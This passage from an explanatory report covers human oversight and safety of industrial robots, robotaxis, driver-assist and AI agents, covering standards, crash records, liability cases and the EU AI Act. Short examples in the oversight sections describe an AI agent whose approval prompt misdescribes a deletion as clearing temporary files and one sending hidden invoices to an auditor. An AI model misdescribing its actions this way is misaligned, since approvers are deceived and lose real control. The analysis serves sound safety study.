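| *C* | How far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 |
| *Z*_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.10 |
| *Z*ᵣ | Possible error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 |

The robot must stay about 1.5 metres from the person, and more than half of that distance allows for the person's own walking. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is a default for when nobody measures the person's speed.

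Reaction time includes the time needed to detect the person. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021), for example, counts data collection and processing on remote computers as part of reaction time. If detection takes 0.4 seconds longer, the person and the robot keep approaching each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second during that delay, which adds 1.04 metres and raises the minimum distance to about 2.5 metres. The robot then needs a clear circle 5 metres across instead of 3, and many factories don't have that much room.

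Fast sensors and brakes greatly reduce the distance a robot must keep from people. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a robot that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100, excluding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position. That figure looks optimistic because it assumes the robot travels only 5 centimetres while stopping from 5 metres per second. If the robot slowed at a steady rate, it would travel 25 centimetres, and the total would be about 0.44 metres. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes research systems that keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away, if they can continuously measure the person's position.

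### Limiting the force of contact

Some jobs require people and robots to touch, or nearly touch. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough for the contact not to injure. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, the energy passed to the person must stay below a threshold that depends on the part of the body. If that part can tolerate a force *F* and behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, the threshold is *F*²/2*k*. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision, ½*μv*², gives the highest safe speed:

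*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

Here *μ* combines the moving mass of the robot, *m*ᵣ, with that of the body part, *m*ₕ, so that 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ. Suppose a chest can tolerate 150 newtons and has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the robot's moving mass is 10 kilograms and the torso's is 40, *μ* is 8 kilograms and the robot may move at about 0.34 metres per second, roughly a fifth of walking pace. (These values are invented too.)

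Force limiting suits light robot arms doing slow work. The force calculation assumes that the person can be pushed away. If the arm traps a hand against a table, the force can keep building until the robot stops or reverses. The tool also matters because a blade can cut at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface.

### What the 2025 standard changed

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the companies that install robots in workplaces. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions. The new Part 2 includes much of ISO/TS 15066, the specification for workspaces that people share with robots. The 2025 edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who can change a robot's speed limit can remove a protection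 without touching the physical guards. Part 1 now covers risks from misuse that designers could reasonably foresee.

The new edition of ISO 10218 defines a "collaborative application", which emphasizes how a company uses a robot. This is sensible, since an arm that is safe handing someone a sponge may not be safe handing them a knife. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety*, the standard also now sorts robots into two classes with different safety requirements, and specifies how to test the maximum force of those in Class I.

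But the standard is for workplaces. Part 1 excludes consumer products and service robots that deal with the public, and Part 2 seems to exclude any setting open to the public (ISO, 2025). These rules do not protect a shopper who meets a delivery robot, even though the shopper has less training than anyone in a factory.

Walking robots have a more basic problem. Cutting the power makes an arm bolted to the floor harmless, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. A robot 1.7 metres tall could land on someone about 1.7 metres away, which is further than the separation distance in the example above. IEEE (2025), a professional body for engineers, found that most existing standards assume robots are fixed or stable when standing still. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks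 of robots moving around.

ISO listed a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from a supplier in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The standard will cover only industrial settings, so a company that puts a humanoid in someone's home will need other rules.

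### How robots kill and injure workers

Most of the robot-related workplace deaths on record happened during maintenance. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 cases in national death records. In 32 of them, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. The records mention maintenance in 24 cases, or 59%. Of the 17 that describe the maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

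The share mentioning maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. The rise may only reflect fuller records, because officials had much more room to describe each death from 2011 onward.

Layne also summarises four investigations. One worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without shutting it down. Another accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck them. A third had climbed on top of a robot to look for maintenance tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle. The fourth was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started moving again. In each case the machine still had power, or nobody had locked it off, and a stationary robot looks the same whether it is switched off or waiting for a signal.

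Non-fatal injuries vary with the type of robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in American reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or fracturing heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, about three quarters of claims involved robotic arms in shared workspaces. This doesn't establish that removing fences is dangerous, because injury counts don't measure the risk per hour spent beside a robot.

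### Why people bypass guards

Layne found a mention of a robot's cell, cage or curtain in about a quarter of the deaths, but that figure doesn't show how many people had bypassed one. The best evidence on bypassing comes from Germany and covers all kinds of machinery. For *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) collected 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies, mainly from safety specialists. Respondents estimated that people had disabled 14% of protective devices permanently and another 23% temporarily.

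In *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a later survey by the German social accident insurance body DGUV, 839 people estimated that workers bypass guards on 27% of machines, and permanently on 10%. DGUV recruited them through trade fairs, journals and social media, which may have attracted people who already thought bypassing was a problem. Most believed it had declined over ten years, but the estimate for woodworking and metalworking was still 40% of machines. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37% of devices, since one machine can have several devices, but it gives little sign of a large improvement.

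Both surveys suggest that people bypass guards that get in the way of necessary work. In the DGUV survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting as one of the tasks for which people most often bypass guards, and about half named setup and repair. A technician may need to watch the machine run with the gate open to find out why a part keeps jamming. Lüken and colleagues also examined 202 bypassed machines and found that some had special operating modes that nobody could use with the guards working. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) lists poor visibility, unreliable guards, disrupted production and weak commitment from managers among the most frequent reasons for bypassing.

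Production pressure is easy to underestimate. In another invented example, a packaging robot jams 20 times in an eight-hour shift. Stopping the robot, locking it off, clearing the jam and restarting takes six minutes, while reaching past a disabled gate switch takes 30 seconds. Over the shift, following the procedure takes two hours, a quarter of the working time, and bypassing it takes ten minutes. If managers set a production target that allows only ten minutes a shift for jams, they have in effect required the bypass, even if the safety manual prohibits it.

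Half of the DGUV respondents said that a superior had known about a bypassed guard at their company or at one they supervised. Where superiors tolerated this, people bypassed guards on an estimated 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere. More than a fifth of respondents had seen the manufacturer's staff bypass guards during installation or servicing. In Lüken and colleagues' study, operators rated the danger of a bypassed guard much lower than inspectors did, as one would expect of people who have reached past a guard hundreds of times without harm.

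The number of resulting injuries is uncertain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) credits the DGUV survey with an estimate of about 10,000 a year. But *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* cites more than 10,000 accidents and eight deaths for 2008, so the estimate may be much older than the survey.

A company that finds a taped-down switch should therefore treat it as a sign of a fault in the machine, as well as a possible breach of discipline. If the cause is frequent jams, it can fix the feeder. If technicians need to see the mechanism, it can fit a window or a camera, or provide a slow mode in which the robot moves only while the technician holds down a button. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) traces much bypassing to machines that offer no safe way to do setup and troubleshooting. The European machinery rules quoted by IBF Solutions require guards to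 be hard to bypass, but also to obstruct the view as little as possible and let essential work go ahead. A guard that is hard to bypass but obstructs the view or essential work gives workers a reason to try to bypass it.

### The driverless crash record

Driverless taxis can't be fenced off, so their safety depends on how they drive. Waymo, which runs the largest American service, publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

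| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 |

Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would be expected to have about 93 over the same distance.

The human drivers' crash rates come from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. Because crash rates vary a lot between neighbourhoods, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

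One adjustment favours Waymo. Many minor crashes are not reported to police, so the company assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The reduction in serious-injury crashes is even larger and involves no such adjustment, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes.

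Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo accepts that it can't separate out sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles sober drivers drive. But it cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day.

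Waymo's vehicles haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so average human drivers would have had only three or four over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo says it needs more miles before it can report deaths separately.

There is little outside assessment of Waymo's safety, but what exists is favourable. One example is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, the insurers' institute that rated driver monitoring. In it, the institute criticises the federal crash database because companies must report crashes but not miles. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate how often those companies' cars crash, and Waymo's results can't be used to judge them. IIHS is also listed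 among Waymo's research partners, so it isn't fully independent.

Some dangers to bystanders never show up in crash statistics. To match police records, Waymo counts only crashes in which its own car hit something or was hit. Its count leaves out near misses, as well as crashes in which a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo taxi and strikes a cyclist. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled its software that December, but the district reported more cases afterwards, and federal investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026. Unlike one human driver's mistake, a fault in shared software can repeat in every car until the company fixes it.

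Emergency scenes raise a similar problem, because a driverless taxi that blocks an ambulance may harm a patient without hitting anyone. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) notes that Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, had repeatedly obstructed emergency crews before the crash that ended its service there. One of its cars had also collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger.

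### Moving again after a crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed against the signal, and oncoming traffic stopped her partway. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

About a twentieth of a second later, the car drove off again. The software had misread the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over to the kerb. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The car stopped only because the software detected a slipping wheel, not because it had recognised a person underneath. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

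Pulling over was meant as a safety measure. Engineers call this kind of stable stop a "minimal risk condition", and pulling over makes sense for a car with a failing sensor in a busy lane. Cruise's cars had drawn heavy criticism for stopping in the road and blocking traffic. Koopman thinks this may have encouraged the company to clear the lane quickly. But after a collision, the risk of moving depends on where the injured person is, and the car didn't have that information.

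If the car had waited a few seconds, remote staff could have seen that it had hit someone before it moved again. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that a car shouldn't move after such a crash until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone underneath it. This can leave a car blocking a lane for several minutes, or even resting on someone, but it is still the better default because rescuers can deal with a stationary car. When rescuers reached this one, they asked Cruise to keep it where it was.

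The taxi could also have avoided the first impact. It was tracking the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for that possibility. When the pedestrian entered the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, immediate braking would still have prevented contact. Investigators commissioned by Cruise pointed out that a human driver might not have reacted that fast. Koopman replies that companies promote driverless cars partly on their superhuman reactions, so they can't use human limits as an excuse when those reactions fail.

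### People who step into the machine's path

The pedestrian in San Francisco had also made a mistake, so the case is a reasonable test of how far a company's duty extends. Nobody can design a car that never hits anyone. If someone steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, and the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs more than 12 metres to stop. It hits the person at about 17 mph, and better sensors could not change that if the van hid the person until then. At 15 mph the same car would stop in just over 5 metres.

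A driverless-car company can't control whether someone steps into the road, so it should expect careless people, especially children, and limit how fast its cars pass a row of parked vans. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That is a good argument about braking, but it doesn't show whether 17 mph was slow enough outside a school at drop-off time.

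In a factory, the separation formula assumes that people walk. A worker who runs at the robot at 3 metres per second covers about 1.6 metres while it reacts and stops, instead of the 0.85 metres covered at walking pace. A company can reasonably ask trained staff not to run, but it should use a higher speed in the calculation if the robot stands beside a fire exit.

Deliberate acts are harder to guard against. CDC (1985), reporting on the die-casting death that Layne mentions, judged that the safeguard had probably been less effective against deliberate than accidental entry. The operator chose to enter, but nobody there seemed to have recognised that the robot could crush someone against a fixed pole. Sensors inside the fence protect such a person because they stop the robot however someone got in. They offer much less protection to a worker who has also disabled them.

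A person may step in front of a driverless taxi because they know it will stop. In San Francisco, men have blocked Waymo cars to harass the women inside. A car that always gives way protects the harasser from injury but leaves the passenger exposed to the harassment. It still shouldn't drive at anyone blocking it, since the software can't reliably tell a harasser from someone confused or injured, and a wrong guess could kill someone. The company can instead protect the passenger by keeping the doors locked, backing the car away if the road is clear and calling the police.

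If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, more of them may walk out in front of one, and traffic will slow down for everyone else. A city can respond by building better crossings or enforcing its existing rules. It would be wrong for a company to make its cars slightly more threatening to keep people out of the road. The people who would fail to get out of the way in time are mostly children, older people and people with disabilities, and few of them would have been trying to take advantage of the car.

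## Who answers when the human safeguard fails

When a driverless taxi hits someone, there is no driver to prosecute. But the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had an operator at the wheel, who was the only person to face criminal charges. Uber settled with the victim's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

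### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Blaming the nearest operator in this way protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when it needed to be lowered. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and the controls didn't let either of them feel what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected its readings, and came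 back when a pilot began to correct the problem.

The pilots made the fatal mistake, but Elish argues that the rules left nobody else to blame for it. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if the handover then fails, and no certificate covers the handover itself. American aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

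Not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests the technicians weren't blamed because they had no way of knowing about the fault and because investigators had traced it before the public heard of the accidents. These cases are few and famous, and were studied mostly through news coverage, so they don't show how often the wrong person is blamed.

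A moral crumple zone differs from ordinary negligence and from a responsibility gap. Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer records after an employee clicks "allow". If the prompt plainly described the deletion and the employee had time to read it, the employee was negligent, because they took less care than a reasonable person would have. If the prompt described the deletion as clearing temporary files and the company still blames the employee, the employee is a moral crumple zone, because whoever designed the prompt deserves more of the blame.

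A responsibility gap exists if nobody can fairly be blamed, for example because neither the employee nor the agent's developers could reasonably have foreseen the deletion. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, since their makers can't fully predict them and their operators can't fully control them. Real gaps are probably rarer than they seem. Often many people each contributed a little, so the blame is hard to divide but still exists. The law can also require someone to pay compensation without blaming anyone.

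The Tempe operator was negligent and also, to some extent, a moral crumple zone. The car's brakes worked, and the operator chose to look at a phone. But Uber's managers and engineers shared the blame because they had removed most of the other protections, and only the operator faced criminal charges.

### What meaningful human control requires

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a person always to be responsible for a decision to kill. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own.

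Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for systems that combine people and machines. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does. A car meets this condition if it brakes because somebody is in the road and would have driven on if the road had been empty. Under the "tracing" condition, the system's actions must trace back to at least one person who designs or uses it, understands what it can do, and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

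On this account, pressing an approval button is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. An officer who confirms targets without understanding how the software chose them doesn't provide that control. A car with no driver could be under meaningful human control if its engineers understood it well enough and answered for what it did.

The Tempe crash shows a difficulty with tracking, which is deciding whose reasons count. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking responded to a human reason, the wish to avoid needless hard braking, but not to the pedestrian's interest in staying alive. Tracing leads at least partly to the engineers who designed the delay, because they understood it and the operator got no alert when it began.

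Liu and Xu note that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. The two conditions help investigators decide whom to question after an accident, but they set no minimum level of understanding or responsiveness, so a court would need a more specific standard.

### "The person approved it, so the person is responsible"

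Companies and investigators often rely on a simpler argument. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The person had adequate information about what the system was about to do.
2. They had enough time to consider it.
3. They had real power to stop it.
4. They would not have suffered for stopping it.

If all four premises are true and the person let the action go ahead, they are responsible for the result. The premises resemble the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. This is unsurprising, since it is unfair to blame people for failing at a job they couldn't do.

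The Tempe operator didn't approve anything, but failing to brake is close enough to test the argument.

The information was available to anyone watching the road. The operator lacked it because they chose to look away, which isn't much of an excuse.

The most doubtful premise is that the operator had time to prevent the death. An attentive driver would have had only about 1.9 seconds between first being able to see the pedestrian and the last chance to stop, and drivers commonly take around 1.5 seconds to react to something unexpected. Even a careful operator might have failed, so the endangerment plea fits the evidence better than the original charge. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly creating a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the conduct caused a death.

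The operator also had the **power** to stop, because the brake pedal and steering wheel worked. She had no reason to expect a **penalty** for braking for a pedestrian, because Uber employed operators to do that.

The argument therefore holds against the operator, with some doubt about time. But its conclusion is only that the operator was responsible, not that nobody else was. People who use it to close an investigation are adding a step that the premises don't support.

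An office worker who approves a misdescribed action is in a very different position. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the request was to send an auditor an ordinary-looking file with raw invoices hidden in it. The worker can take a minute to consider the request and can deny it without any obvious penalty. The argument still fails because the worker lacked adequate information.

A company can reasonably expect a worker to open the file for one unusual request. But a worker who handles 50 requests a day and spends five minutes checking the history of each would spend more than four hours on checks. An employer who wants this done has to provide the time for it, and few would. The agent's developer can do much more about the problem by having the prompt show where the file's contents came from.

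Accurate descriptions of single actions may not be enough either. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that 47 separately approved steps can add up to an outcome nobody authorised, and argues that giving an agent an open-ended instruction is closer to granting a licence than defining a task. This puts some responsibility back on the user. Someone who tells an agent to "sort out the database" and leaves it alone has accepted the risk that it will do the job badly, but not the risk that it will describe a deletion as something else.

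### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Governments often rely on the same argument in advance, allowing officials to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that call for such oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input.

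Green finds two flaws in these policies. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and get little help from explanations. This leads to the second flaw. An agency that can point to a human overseer can more easily adopt a program that it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Vendors and senior officials can then praise the program when it works and blame its failures on the overseer.

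Green's examples make the second flaw fairly convincing. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a program that scores the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to deserve that influence.

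Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before using it for important decisions. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show experimentally that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Without that evidence, the agency couldn't use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Because senior officials would be on record as having chosen the algorithm, they would find it harder to blame a clerk later.

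Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a weak check is better than none. Even the distracted testers in Anthropic's study stopped some dangerous commands. A person who has lost a benefit also needs a named human to contact, which a program can't provide. And waiting for experiments harms people if the officials deciding in the meantime are less accurate or more biased than the algorithm.

Whether a weak check helps depends on what the agency would do without it. Suppose a hypothetical program makes 100 harmful errors a year and an overseer catches 15 of them. If the agency would use the same program anyway, the overseer reduces the harm from 100 errors to 85. But if the agency skips repairs that would have halved the errors because it has been promised oversight, people are left with 85 errors instead of 50. Green agrees that governments shouldn't simply remove overseers. The dispute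 is about whether an overseer's presence should count as a reason to approve the program, and it shouldn't unless someone has measured what the overseer catches.

A nominal overseer can also deprive people of legal protection. Wilson, Swana and colleagues observe in *Humanwashing* (2026) that rights under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can depend on whether a decision rests "solely" on automated processing. An organisation may escape the corresponding duties by adding a person to the process, even if that person changes nothing. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

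The stronger argument for making the overseer responsible is that it gives the public a named contact, but an agency can provide one without doing so. It can name a manager who has the authority to correct decisions and suspend the program. That manager can help a person who lost a benefit far more than the clerk who had nine seconds to review the file.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the most important oversight rule now awaiting enforcement. Its main duty falls on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, which must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Providers build the necessary measures into the system where technically feasible, and they can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

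An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and overrule and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

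These duties fall on organisations rather than on the overseer personally, which is a good start. The articles cover the overseer's information and authority fairly well, but they don't set a minimum time for a decision or expressly protect an overseer who displeases a manager by overruling the machine. Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since even physicians trained in AI did much worse when given flawed recommendations.

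The Act sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer has to catch. Huang adds that it doesn't specify whether people should oversee single operations or the overall outcome. Wilson and colleagues think the legal meaning of effective oversight is still unclear. A provider could therefore install a stop button, write a manual and claim to have complied, and a regulator would have to argue about what "effective" means.

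Technical standards could settle some of this. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission originally wanted these standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. In October 2025 they announced measures to finish the most important ones by the end of 2026. The most relevant draft is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

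The missing standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the rules. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until those dates, Article 14 describes what careful companies should prepare for, but no authority can enforce it.

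Article 14 also doesn't give an injured person a claim for compensation. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume that a product was defective if the technology makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. But it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone rejected for a job by a biased program.

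### Immunity for the user in charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes responsibility away from the person in the driving seat before any crash happens. If the government authorises a car to drive itself, the person who could take over becomes a "user in charge". While the car drives itself, that person cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The company that obtained the authorisation, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers instead to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. Giving the regulator false safety information is a crime.

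Under an earlier law from 2018, the car's insurer pays injured people without waiting for anyone to settle who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Even with this immunity, the user must be fit to drive, which rules out being drunk, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car asks the user to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. The car must still be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, for example because they are asleep.

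The Act's main strength is that it relieves the driver of both the job of watching and the blame. A car can't qualify if it needs someone to monitor it, so the Act would not have helped the Tempe operator or someone using Tesla's FSD. For cars like these, the Act's most useful provision makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead drivers into thinking it can drive itself. The government has been aiming to implement the whole scheme in the second half of 2027.

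### The Benavides verdict

In the United States, moving responsibility from a driver to a manufacturer usually takes a lawsuit. The most important test so far concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

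McGee seems to fit the approval argument perfectly. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists among the undisputed facts McGee's admission that watching for stop signs was the driver's job. A driver looking ahead would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at McGee's speed, and nothing prevented McGee from braking.

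However, Tesla also had data showing that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of owning the car. McGee often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but didn't significantly restrict McGee's use of the feature. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but its software let drivers use it on rural roads like this one. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but gave no audible alert.

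Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. Judge Beth Bloom rejected this in June 2025 because an injury can have several legal causes, as long as each was a substantial factor. Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn drivers about the danger of not watching the road because that danger was obvious. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious, given the product's name and what Elon Musk had said about it.

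Causation is the weakest part of the case against Tesla. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot, and that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating. Drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. The jury had to decide that a better design would probably have kept McGee more attentive, which is plausible given the 23 strikeouts but impossible to prove.

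In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, its share of the total, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In November it was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

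Other groups have joined the appeal because the verdict could affect other products. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce say it could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Both effects are possible, but in this case Tesla could have reduced its risk without giving up the technology, for example by locking out a driver who kept ignoring the system.

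Even if the verdict survives, it protects bystanders more than users. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. The jury found the driver 67% responsible, and in most states a driver with that share of the blame would have collected nothing. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla. A driver misled by the product's name and advertising can therefore still bear the whole loss.

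Lawsuits are also slow. More than seven years after the crash, the appeal was still undecided, whereas under the British scheme an insurer would pay first and argue with the manufacturer afterwards. Driver immunity works for a car that really can drive without supervision. If the car still needs a watcher, immunity would remove a reason to watch, so it makes more sense to keep the driver responsible and also make the manufacturer pay for a design that encourages inattention.

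An employee who approves an agent's actions has no immunity like the British one. Employers generally have to compensate outsiders for mistakes that employees make at work, so the employee's main risk is discipline or dismissal. The employer can remove much of that risk without a new law by promising not to punish anyone for approving an action that the prompt misdescribed, or for blocking one that turned out to be harmless.

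## Testing whether a human safeguard works

An employer that promises not to punish honest mistakes may still not know how many mistakes its reviewers make. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate, so a company that relies on a reviewer has to set its own standard and check whether the reviewer meets it. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways organise this work around a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

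### A safety case for one reviewer

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers and must ask a reviewer before it sends money to a new account. "A human approves every new payment" describes a procedure, and the company could follow it perfectly while losing money every week. A claim that someone can test would be that, at up to 100 requests an hour, reviewers stop at least 95% of wrong payments before the money leaves and wrongly stop no more than 5% of correct ones. (The example and its thresholds are invented.)

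The company then lists the conditions that must be true for the claim to hold. Gaube and colleagues supply a good checklist: the relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, interpret it correctly, and be able to act, and the intervention has to be feasible at that moment. For each condition, the company needs evidence and a list of defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the argument.

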